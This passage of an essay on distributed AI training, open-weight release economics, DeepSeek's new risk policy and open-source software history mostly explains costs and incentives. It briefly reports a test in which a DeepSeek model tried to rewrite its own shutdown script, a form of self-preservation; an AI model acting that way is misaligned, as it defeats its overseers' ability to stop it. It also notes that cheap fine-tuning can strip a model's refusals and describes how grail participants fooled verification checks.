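4. The machine uploaded the attempts with evidence that it had used the right model. Validators checked a sample, usually within a minute, and expelled anyone whose work failed.
5. The cluster trained on 4,096 accepted attempts in eight smaller steps, then published the next version.

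In the main run, sending the weights took 14 minutes and a full set of attempts was ready about 29 minutes later, for a total of about 43 minutes. The cluster needed only about 21 minutes to train on each set, so Prime Intellect let attempts lag two rounds behind.

The cluster learned from each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem:

advantage = score − average score of the group

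Ignoring the length penalty, if 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. But if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from the group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this happening is

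p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

The chance that a group of answers is useless for training is almost zero for a problem the model solves half the time. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the chance is 85%, so contributors would have to generate about seven groups to get a useful one. Prime Intellect discarded the useless groups and requested more until it had a full set. It had also removed problems that were too easy or too hard for a smaller model. In an earlier test without this filtering, the model's scores had barely improved.

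Jaghouar and colleagues report that the contributors' machines did four to four and a half times as much computing as the training cluster, and they expect the contributors' share to grow as tasks get harder. The figure is hard to interpret because writing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. A ratio of 4.5 would therefore mean that contributors wrote at least 13 tokens for every one the cluster trained on. Either Prime Intellect threw away most of the attempts, or the figure measures the chips' capacity rather than the arithmetic they did.

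### Checking that strangers did the work

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model and passing off its attempts as the larger model's. To guard against this, Prime Intellect used a check that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues developed in *TOPLOC* (2025).

Just before a model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine takes the 128 largest of these numbers and encodes their sizes and positions in a 258-byte fingerprint. A validator with the same weights then runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint. Checking the text this way can be up to a hundred times faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

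The numbers never match exactly because different chips round differently, but rounding has little effect on the largest ones. TOPLOC therefore allows up to 38 of the 128 to differ noticeably in size and limits the smaller differences among the rest. Honest machines with different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, though Ong and colleagues warn that it might miss a slightly fine-tuned copy of the right model.

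A more serious weakness is that the fingerprint shows which model processed the text, but not which model wrote it. A cheater can have a small model write the attempt, then run it through the large model to get a valid fingerprint.

Participants did this in grail, a reinforcement learning network on Bittensor that used a similar check. Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports that other participants edited the first few words of an attempt and put the answer there, so the model no longer had to reason. Templar added a check on how likely the right model would have been to choose each token, because text from a small model tends to contain more tokens that the large one would rarely choose. INTELLECT-2 also included a check of this kind, but Templar says its own version still can't rule out every such trick.

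Contributors also have to trust whoever does the checking. Prime Intellect ran the training cluster, the validators and the service that assigned work, and chose the base model and the tasks. The contributors had little more say than the people who supplied chips for Covenant-72B. But unlike contributors to a Pluralis-style network, they downloaded the complete model every round, so anyone who disliked Prime Intellect's plans could have left with a recent copy.

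### What the run achieved

According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2. The number of people was probably much smaller, since Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name or username, at least one of whom seems to be a coauthor.

Prime Intellect's model improved only slightly on its starting point, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 math problems, the average score rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, which is less than one extra problem. Scores rose by 0.1 points on the 2025 competition and 1.7 points on a programming test. The score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%, probably because the training covered only math and programming. The model also did not learn to keep to a requested length.

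Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the base model, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but it makes INTELLECT-2 much better evidence that the system worked than that a crowd can greatly improve a good model.

### A single cluster for INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect went back to a data center for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of training on 512 H200 chips in one cluster, with fast links between the servers. The training started from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. Renting the cluster for two months at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.5 million.

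The training was still asynchronous. About three-quarters of the servers wrote attempts while the rest trained, and attempts could be up to eight steps old. The system swapped in new weights while the model was partway through an attempt. Without this, each step would have taken more than twice as long.

Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why they used a single cluster. Slow connections alone wouldn't have ruled out distributed reinforcement learning. The model takes up 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it at INTELLECT-2's speed would take 48 minutes, or about two of the run's 25-minute steps. But few volunteers have a machine that can hold a model that large. The team also began with supervised fine-tuning, which needs the same frequent exchange of updates as pretraining. The first stage of fine-tuning alone used about 217 billion tokens, nearly 15 times the 14.8 billion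 that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant's chat version.

Prime Intellect had more experience of distributed reinforcement learning than almost anyone, yet it chose a cluster for INTELLECT-3, a more ambitious model. This suggests that a cluster was the easier way to get a good result for anyone able to rent one. Epoch AI is more optimistic and thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger distributed runs. Much of the model's software could work across several sites, but Prime Intellect didn't need strangers' computers to build the model.

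### Distributed runs since INTELLECT-3

Later projects have greatly reduced the amount of data needed to send new weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's weights look exactly the same after each step of reinforcement learning.

This happens because the steps are tiny and the machines that write attempts store each weight with limited precision. In the common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical step moves it by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take around 26 steps in the same direction. The cluster keeps a more precise copy of the weights and sends only the 16-bit values that have changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes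 without losing any information.

Miahi later used the method at Pluralis in a July 2026 run that used ordinary Macs. According to Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, 14 Macs in four countries generated the model's attempts at answers while a single B200 chip did the training. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which stayed usable throughout. The 8.3-billion-parameter model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million research abstracts. Its first-try accuracy on new questions rose from 29% to 63%.

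The typical update was 82 megabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about seven seconds. Downloading the full model would have taken 12 minutes. The run took 444 steps of about 140 seconds each, or roughly 17 hours. An eight-B200 machine costs $50 an hour, so renting one B200 for that long at the same rate per GPU would cost about $110.

The Macs also stored the weights less precisely than the B200 and ran different software, so they sometimes computed a different probability for the same token. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists such mismatches among the main problems in this kind of training, even inside a data center. Miahi's system ignored a token if the two probabilities differed by more than 0.2 and training on it would have widened the gap. The probabilities differed by that much for only 0.08% of tokens.

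Song and colleagues give a rule for how much work the contributors must do to keep the training chips busy:

attempts needed per minute = k × R / (k × T − B)

A training cluster uses R attempts per round, trains on them for T minutes, and publishes new weights every k rounds, which take B minutes to reach contributors. If contributors write nothing while they wait for the weights, they must then write kR/(kT − B) attempts per minute to keep up with the cluster. With 4,096 attempts per round, 22 minutes of training and 14 minutes of sending, roughly as in INTELLECT-2, that is 512 attempts per minute if the cluster publishes every round, but only 273 if it publishes every second round. Training on attempts written with slightly older weights can therefore nearly halve the number of machines a project has to recruit.

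Supervised fine-tuning is also possible over the internet. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous Research reports training the same ByteDance base model twice, once conventionally and once on 24 machines in separate data centers. The distributed version scored better on a set of tests. But the two runs used different training algorithms, so the result shows only that training across data centers did no obvious harm, not that it improved the model.

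Two big limits remain on who can take part. The first is that every machine that generates attempts must hold the whole model, as Miahi points out, and the best open models have become enormous. A contributor to a similar run on Kimi K3 would need roughly two eight-chip H200 servers, so the contributors would mostly be companies. The second is that the training itself still happens in one place. Miahi and Belilovsky have tested a way to divide it among several sites, using a compressed form of DiLoCo, but in their 7-billion-parameter example, each site would need a connection of 2.6 gigabits per second to keep its chips busy 90% of the time.

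Payment rules can concentrate the work further. Grail pays participants in proportion to the fourth power of their share of the attempts, so someone who submits twice as many earns 16 times as much. The rule stops people from splitting one machine into several fake identities, but it favors whoever owns the most chips. The most productive participant submitted more than 7,000 attempts every six minutes, while one A100 chip running the standard software produced about 128.

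### What one person can change

One person can fine-tune a large model without a network at all by training only a small correction to it. In low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices for each large one:

W′ = W + B × A

W is an original matrix, and W′ is the version the model now uses. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. This pair of matrices, called an adapter, contains 163,840 numbers, 160 times fewer than W.

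Low-rank adaptation mainly saves memory. Ordinary training of a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 512 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. With low-rank adaptation, the fixed weights take 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training an adapter with about 0.2 billion parameters adds just over 3 gigabytes, plus some working memory. This fits on a single H200. The finished adapter is a file of about 400 megabytes, and people can keep several for the same base model and switch between them.

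Training can be remarkably cheap too. Suppose someone wants to fine-tune this model on ten million tokens, or about a hundred books. The standard formula gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which takes one chip about 80 minutes at 40% of its top speed and costs less than $3. Preparing good examples will usually cost far more than the chip.

For that money, someone can change a model's tone, make it use a company's document format, or reduce its refusals on a particular subject. If a computer can score the task, they can also use reinforcement learning to teach the model a narrow skill, as Miahi did with searching. Adding a large body of new knowledge is harder. A rank-16 adapter can change the output of each matrix in only 16 independent directions out of 5,120, which is often enough to adjust a behavior but may be too few to teach the model a new field. A higher rank allows more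 change but needs more memory.

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model fairly little, even when it can adjust every weight. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding that it alters only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. This suggests that most of the base model is preserved, though the change isn't necessarily low-rank, since altering even a few weights can shift the model in many directions.

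### How much of the ability comes from the base

Outsiders have more power over models if post-training creates new abilities than if it mostly brings out what the base model could already do. The Mac run provides evidence for both views. Before training, the model answered 29% of the questions correctly on the first try and 60% at least once in eight tries. After training, it answered 63% correctly on the first try, so much of the gain could have come from doing reliably what it had already done occasionally. But the eight-try score also rose, to 83%, so the model was now answering questions that it had probably been very unlikely to get right before.

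Grail seems to be stronger evidence for post-training, though part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to give answers in the form the test expected. Grail raised a small Qwen model's score on a set of math problems from 12.7% to 47.6%, about the same as a conventional run achieved. But Alibaba had already trained this model to follow instructions, and such a low starting score may mean that it often got the form wrong.

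INTELLECT-3 is the best test, because Z.ai had post-trained the same base itself. Z.ai also made GLM-4.5, which has about three times as many parameters:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai's post-training) | INTELLECT-3 (same base) | GLM-4.5 (larger base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition math | 82.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 61.5% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, many academic subjects | 73.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
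| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 13.3% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

Better post-training helped more than a larger base in math and programming. The larger model stayed ahead on the three tests that depend more on knowledge, though its MMLU-Pro score came from a different tester and its lead on the last test is tiny. This fits the view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, while post-training strongly affects how well it reasons with that knowledge.

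Some of INTELLECT-3's post-training was distillation, because two of the main sources of its fine-tuning data contained reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. Prime Intellect relied on one Chinese lab for the base model and another for many of the training examples, so some of the apparent effect of post-training came from DeepSeek's much larger model.

Further reinforcement learning may also bring diminishing returns. INTELLECT-2 improved little on its base model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and Jaghouar and colleagues found that base harder to train stably than another model with the same pretraining. But INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its run ended, so its developers had not reached the limit of what they could get from GLM-4.5-Air.

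Frontier labs now put a large share of their computing into post-training, though they seldom publish the exact amount. This helps distributed projects because more of the work now suits slow connections, but it also raises the amount of computing they need to keep up. If half the computing in a training run the size of Grok 4's went to reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of that half went to generating the model's attempts at tasks, those attempts alone would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times as much as all of Covenant-72B's pretraining. A network could divide this work among thousands of machines without much trouble from slow links, but it would still need enough chips to do it.

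### The base still has to come from someone

Prime Intellect and Nous Research have both pretrained models over the internet, but they built their most useful models on other companies' base models. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists models the company built on Qwen and Meta's Llama.

Distributed training groups had good reason to start from downloaded models, since even Covenant-72B, which was trained from scratch, was years behind the frontier at release. Prime Intellect could improve GLM-4.5-Air by several points on many benchmarks, but it would have needed far more compute to train an equally good base model itself.

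An adapter depends even more on its base model, because it is a set of corrections to that model's weights. If Alibaba releases a better model, someone with an adapter for the old one normally has to train a new adapter. The examples, tasks and automatic checkers are easier to reuse. Prime Intellect runs a public collection of more than 500 training tasks and environments, which people can use with any suitable model. But if companies stopped publishing new base models, people would have to keep adapting the old ones or pretrain their own.

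## Whether companies will keep releasing weights

Companies continued to publish good models throughout 2026, but several of the largest now withhold their best models and publish weaker ones. Moonshot is the main exception. DeepSeek has said it will publish its most capable models only under strict conditions.

### Why a company gives a model away

By the time a company decides whether to publish a finished model, it has already paid for the training. The decision depends on two other amounts:

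gain from release = extra profit on other products + value of new developers, recruits and goodwill

cost of release = profit from being the only seller of the model

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train but trails the frontier, so selling it exclusively would earn only $20 million. If publishing it would bring in $50 million of other business, the company should publish, even though it will still have lost $50 million overall. A company can therefore be right to publish every model it has and still be unable to afford another. If its next model is among the best and could earn $300 million from exclusive sales, publishing that one would cost the company $250 million, assuming it again brought in $50 million of other business.

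Companies have at least five reasons to publish, and each can end:

| Reason to publish | Whom it fits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Free models increase demand for something else the company sells | Nvidia, Meta | When selling the model would earn more |
| Publishing attracts developers, investors and recruits | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | When the company is well known and needs revenue more than attention |
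| Users of the model may also buy hosting | Alibaba | When other hosts take most of that business |
| The government favors open models | Chinese labs, national projects | When the government changes its mind |
| The model is too weak to sell at frontier prices | Meta in the Llama years, Baidu | When the company catches up |

If labs release weights mainly because they trail the frontier, they will probably stop as they approach it, though a chipmaker would probably continue however good its models become.

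### Meta's change of policy

In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". He also pointed out that Meta, unlike the closed labs, didn't make its money by selling access to models. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened (Fortune, 2025).

Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release its weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), people could use the model in Meta's apps, and a few select customers could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this limited access made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, though Meta hoped to open later versions. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis' index, with 52 points against 57 for the two leaders. Meta withheld the weights just as the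 company came back within reach of the frontier, which is what the trailing explanation predicts.

Meta then began releasing weights again. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, and promised an open version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes digital rights campaigner Matt Lane, who agreed about openness but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

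Meta released the larger model on October 15. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two desktop Macs. Many developers can use it for free, but the license limits commercial use. By then Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3 and a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. It would not promise to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and it is keeping Muse Wonder closed. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors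 to keep their most powerful models secret.

Meta used to publish its best model and now publishes an older one. This may be a stable policy, because once Meta has a better model to sell, it loses little revenue by giving the older one away. Users still gain a great deal. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without them, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. But if every company did the same as Meta, no open model would match the best closed ones.

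### OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI adopted a similar policy before Meta did. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a permissive license. It said the larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and presented the pair as a complement to its paid services. Two days later it released GPT-5, a better model than either, and kept it closed.

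These releases show that a frontier lab will publish useful weights when they don't threaten its main product. Many developers downloaded gpt-oss-120b, but it was unlikely to limit what OpenAI could charge for GPT-5.

Nvidia has a more durable reason to publish, because it sells chips, which people need to run any model, including its own Nemotron series. When it announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the models as an open platform for developers building AI agents. Nvidia also publishes training data, including most of the text used for Motif 3. Artzi suggests that Nvidia is also protecting its chip sales, because if many companies train and run models, fewer of them will be large enough to design their own chips and stop buying Nvidia's.

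This motive doesn't end when Nvidia's models get better, since a better free model should sell more chips. But Nvidia's best customers are the frontier labs and their cloud partners, and it may not want to undercut them with a free model as good as the labs' own. It could get most of the benefit from a model good enough to keep many smaller companies in business.

### The Chinese developers

Chinese labs have several of these motives, in addition to their shortage of chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that DeepSeek's success showed Chinese startups how an open release could attract investment and talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing, since its real advantage was its team, and that openness helped it attract good engineers.

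Baidu and Alibaba fit the trailing explanation fairly well. Baidu had kept its models closed but began publishing some flagship weights as open Chinese models spread, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Alibaba had released three closed models in a row by July 2026, but in early December it released the weights of a Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters. A small model like this can bring developers to Alibaba's cloud without giving away the company's best models.

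Catching up with the frontier doesn't always lead a lab to close its models. Moonshot published the weights of both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, even though they were among the best models in the world. Its license may explain part of this, because the terms for large hosts let Moonshot earn money from other companies' hosting, which a lab with a fully permissive license can't do.

One company's choices don't give much reason for confidence, though. In mid-October, when neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had published a major model since the summer, Lambert wrote that the industry was asking where they had gone. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a few weeks later, but a pause of two or three months had been enough to make people wonder whether the releases would continue.

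Government policy could change the incentives for all the Chinese labs at once. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Artzi suspects that the state supports many of the open releases, but admits that outsiders can't tell how financially independent the labs are. If the labs do rely on subsidies, they might keep releasing models that lose money for as long as the state thinks the influence is worth the cost.

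### DeepSeek's conditions for release

DeepSeek had said it published all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with them. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to release the weights. DeepSeek can therefore approve a model for hosted use without ever releasing its weights.

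DeepSeek separates the two because its safety filters run on its own servers and don't come with the weights. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will therefore test it without those filters. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists three questions for each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the risk enough.

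DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, and places it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of whether it crosses DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a gradual release, and approval by an ethics committee |
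| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

The tiers apply to each area separately. A model with mediocre overall scores could still reach L3 for hacking.

The policy leaves DeepSeek free to publish a great deal. It doesn't rule out any level of ability in advance, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, partly because defenders can run them on their own computers. The comparison also becomes easier to pass as other labs publish. If Moonshot releases a model that is better at hacking than any earlier open one, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 for hacking may become L1. This makes sense if the question is how much danger DeepSeek would add to what people can already download, but the least cautious lab can then lower the requirements for DeepSeek.

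The conditions are strictest for models that match the best closed ones in a dangerous skill. If DeepSeek kept such a model on its own servers, a security team that wanted it would depend on DeepSeek much as it now depends on Anthropic. A hospital or a law firm might lose a good general model too, because one dangerous skill puts the whole model in L3.

Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek has withheld a model for safety or for profit, because it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits and hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product, safety and legal teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does promise to keep model testers independent of the people who release models, and to explain in each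 model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it released the model.

### Whether open models depend on closed ones

Closed labs' own models may be helping competitors build theirs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

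Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Zuckerberg also defended it in the August essay, where he argued for protecting "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe" and warned that the United States couldn't lead if it restricted itself. Meta had been struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it also stood to gain from this principle.

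The bigger disagreement is about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

Prices give a rough idea of what distillation could replace. The first stage of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning used about 217 billion tokens. Buying that many output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million, would cost

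217,000 × $20 ≈ $4.3 million.

A serious lab could easily afford this if it could get around the account limits. Buying 15.1 trillion tokens, the number used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, would cost about $300 million, a hundred times the cost of the chips for that run. Distillation can therefore save a lab much of the post-training work, but the lab still needs a huge supply of other text and a large cluster.

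Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations because of the timing. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had been available only for three days in June and since July 1. Moonshot would have had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. It could have learned from older American models, but K3 ranked above nearly all of them, so Moonshot must have added a good deal of its own.

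Distillation most likely makes following cheaper and faster but isn't the only reason followers can keep up. Closed labs could test this by delaying public access to their best models, which Lambert expects them to do anyway. If the US official is right, open models should then fall further behind. But closed labs couldn't take back what open models have already learned, and other developers can distill from open models. Prime Intellect, for example, trained INTELLECT-3 partly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

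Distillation also makes open models look cheaper to produce than they are. If followers took enough revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic to make them cut research, the followers would have less to learn from and would have to pay for more of the work themselves.

### Who else could pay

Artzi's worry about money is more serious for frontier models than for those a year or so behind. A university found about $3 million of chip time for K2-Horizon's main run, but a run like Grok 4's would cost over 200 times as much.

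Meta may have found a way to recover some of the cost. According to Vercel, it charges much less for Muse Spark 1.2 if customers let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. Tunguz argues that this trade solves the business model problem for American open-source AI, and puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $12 a month for someone who uses 10 million. He also points out that large companies' contracts usually forbid suppliers from training on their data. The bigger problem is that Meta collects data only from people who use its own service. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open at home sends Meta no money or data, so the trade may help pay for training a model but gives Meta no direct reason to publish it.

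Governments have different reasons from companies for releasing weights, and most of the national projects that CNAS studied had done so or planned to. But their budgets are small by frontier standards. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed a total of $152 million over five years to fully open models from AI2, about a fifth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. Public money on this scale can produce good models for research, translation and other specific tasks. To keep up with the frontier, a government would have to increase its spending rapidly every year.

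A consortium could share the cost. More than a thousand researchers collaborated on BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on a French public supercomputer and published in 2022. Training it on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than Covenant-72B and roughly 1,300 times less than Grok 4. A consortium of companies could afford far more. If the 270 signatories of the July letter evenly split the cost of a $2 billion model, each would pay about $7.4 million, which would be trivial for Microsoft but far too much for many startups.

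Every signatory could download the finished model whether or not it had paid, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Nvidia, Microsoft and a few others might gain enough to pay for most of it anyway, but they would then choose what to train. Contributor ownership, as in Pluralis's design, prevents this free-riding by keeping the weights secret, so the resulting model wouldn't be open.

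## Open-source software as a precedent

Supporters of open weights often point out that free software once seemed unlikely to trouble large companies and now runs most of the internet. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* opens with this comparison. Over about thirty years, open-source software, which anyone may read, copy, change and pass on, has replaced several incumbents on servers and pushed Microsoft to improve its neglected web browser, while Google has used it to build a dominant position in phones.

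### Linux on servers

In the 1990s, many companies ran their servers on Windows or on a version of Unix, an older operating system that Sun, IBM and others sold with their own expensive machines. Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, worked much like Unix but cost nothing and ran on ordinary PC hardware. *Halloween Document I (Version 1.17)* (1998), an internal Microsoft memo by Vinod Valloppillil that leaked that October, described Linux as a threat on servers but probably not on desktops, and predicted that it would eventually take over the market for Unix on PC-type chips.

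Valloppillil was right about Unix. In 2002, Linux had 23.1% of new server licenses and Unix had 11%, according to IDC market research cited in InformationWeek's *Windows And Linux Gain Ground* (2003). But Windows rose from 50.5% to 55.1% that year, while Linux gained less than a point. In Galli's *Server OS Numbers at Issue* (2007), a director at the chipmaker AMD estimated that Windows had grown from about half of the market in 2000 to about 70%, and Linux from 10% to 20%. Unix's share of revenue held up longer than its share of licenses because Unix machines were so expensive. Datamation (2004) put Unix at 39.6% of that year's server revenue, still ahead of Windows.

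So Linux first hurt the product it could most easily replace, while Microsoft kept growing. Linux caught up much later. In 2017, Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux, had 32.7% of the server market by IDC's count, second only to Microsoft. A more recent estimate in the University of North Dakota's *Linux vs Windows* gives Linux 63.1% of servers and Windows 27.4%, though the listed shares add up to more than 100%. License counts miss free installations, so the early figures probably understate Linux's use.

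### Apache and Firefox against Microsoft

Free software won faster on the web. Apache is a web server, a program that sends pages to browsers. It began in 1995 as a set of patches to a server from NCSA, a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, according to Dürst's *Apache Web server overview*. The server's main developer had left NCSA, and its users decided to continue the work themselves. By January 1998, Apache and its derivatives ran 50.24% of the 1.8 million sites in a survey that the Apache Group (1998) cited. Netcraft's *April 2005 Web Server Survey* (2005) gave Apache 70% of active sites and Microsoft 22%.

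O'Reilly credits Apache's design as much as its license. Apache had a small core and a clean way to add modules, so people could extend it without asking permission. OpenOffice was also open source, but its developers had built it as one large piece, and it never attracted much of a community.

Microsoft never recovered in web servers. Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) found nginx, another open-source program, on 43.9% of web-facing computers, Apache on 18.8% and Microsoft's software on 5.7%. Counted by active sites, Cloudflare led with 23.5%. Cloudflare handles traffic for other people's websites, so visitors to nearly a quarter of active sites now go through one company, even though anyone can run a good web server for free.

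Firefox had an effect on Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, though it never came close to replacing it. After beating Netscape, Microsoft had cut its browser team from about 1,000 people to a few dozen, according to an analyst quoted in *Firefox Web browser taking a bite out of Internet Explorer's market share* (Bass, 2005). Firefox, built from code that Netscape had published, came out in November 2004. By February, it had 5.7% of the US market, and Internet Explorer had fallen below 90%, from a peak of 97%. That month, Microsoft announced a major upgrade to Internet Explorer, which *New Web Browser Challenges Microsoft* (Maclean's, 2005) describes as a response to Firefox.

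Microsoft said it was speeding up its security work, and it might have had to do so anyway. But a US government security team had told people they could protect themselves by switching browsers, and this advice threatened Microsoft much more once there was a good browser to switch to. As with OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, customers could benefit from the free alternative without using it.

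Firefox reached a browser share of nearly 10% by the end of 2005, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Firefox Held Nearly 10 Percent Share at Year's End* (2006). Twenty years later it had 4.5% of desktop browsing and Google's Chrome had 73.7%, according to eMarketer's *Chrome cements dominance as Edge falters in browser race*. Firefox also came to depend on Google for money. Fortune (2024) reported that $510 million of the Mozilla Foundation's $593 million in annual revenue came from Google's payments for search. Anyone may copy Firefox's code and continue developing it without Google's money, but they would need another way to pay programmers.

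### Android

Google bought Android in 2005 and publishes the operating system's source code. By 2018, about 80% of smart mobile devices ran it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018). But the published code covers only the basic functions of a phone. It leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store, which supplied more than 90% of the apps people downloaded on Android.

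Phone makers considered the Play Store essential. To install Google's apps, they had to promise not to sell even one device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. Amazon had used its right to copy the code to make its own version, Fire OS. The Commission found that Google's terms stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices. Amazon had the code, the money and the engineers, but a manufacturer that sold Fire OS phones would have lost the Play Store on all its other phones.

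Google also required manufacturers to install its search app. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, but less than 25% on Windows phones, where Microsoft's Bing came preinstalled. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, and a lower court later reduced the fine slightly. In July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the reduced fine and the finding against the ban on unapproved versions of Android (*Google Android*, 2026).

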